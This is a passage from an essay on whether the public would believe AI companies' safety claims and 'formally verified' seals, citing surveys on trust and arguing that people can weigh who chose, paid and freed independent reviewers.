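A "formally verified" seal would rule out false theorems, but a customer who sees only the seal can't tell an easy theorem from a hard one. Edelman's result suggests that the companies most eager to advertise the seal could be those with the weakest specifications, unless someone else sets a minimum standard for them.

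### Whose safety claims people would believe

Polls suggest that AI companies start with little public trust. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, based on interviews the year before, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed shared each of these doubts, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the public's distrust.

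People seem more willing to believe outsiders. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. A University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries that year found more confidence in universities and research institutions than in companies or governments. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurances such as monitoring or independent verification.

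People may overestimate how much assurances would affect them, because seals generally made no difference in Wischnewski's experiment. None of these polls mentioned formal proofs or asked people whose safety claims they would believe. The interviews also took place before most of the events of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

The preference for independent experts is sensible, and laypeople can act on it. Someone who can't read a specification can still find out who chose the reviewers, who paid them and whether they were free to publish an unfavourable answer. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results would do fairly well on these questions, and better than an auditor hired by an AI company to review its own work. The answers don't show whether a proof is right, but they help the public decide whose word to take, as O'Neill asks it to do.
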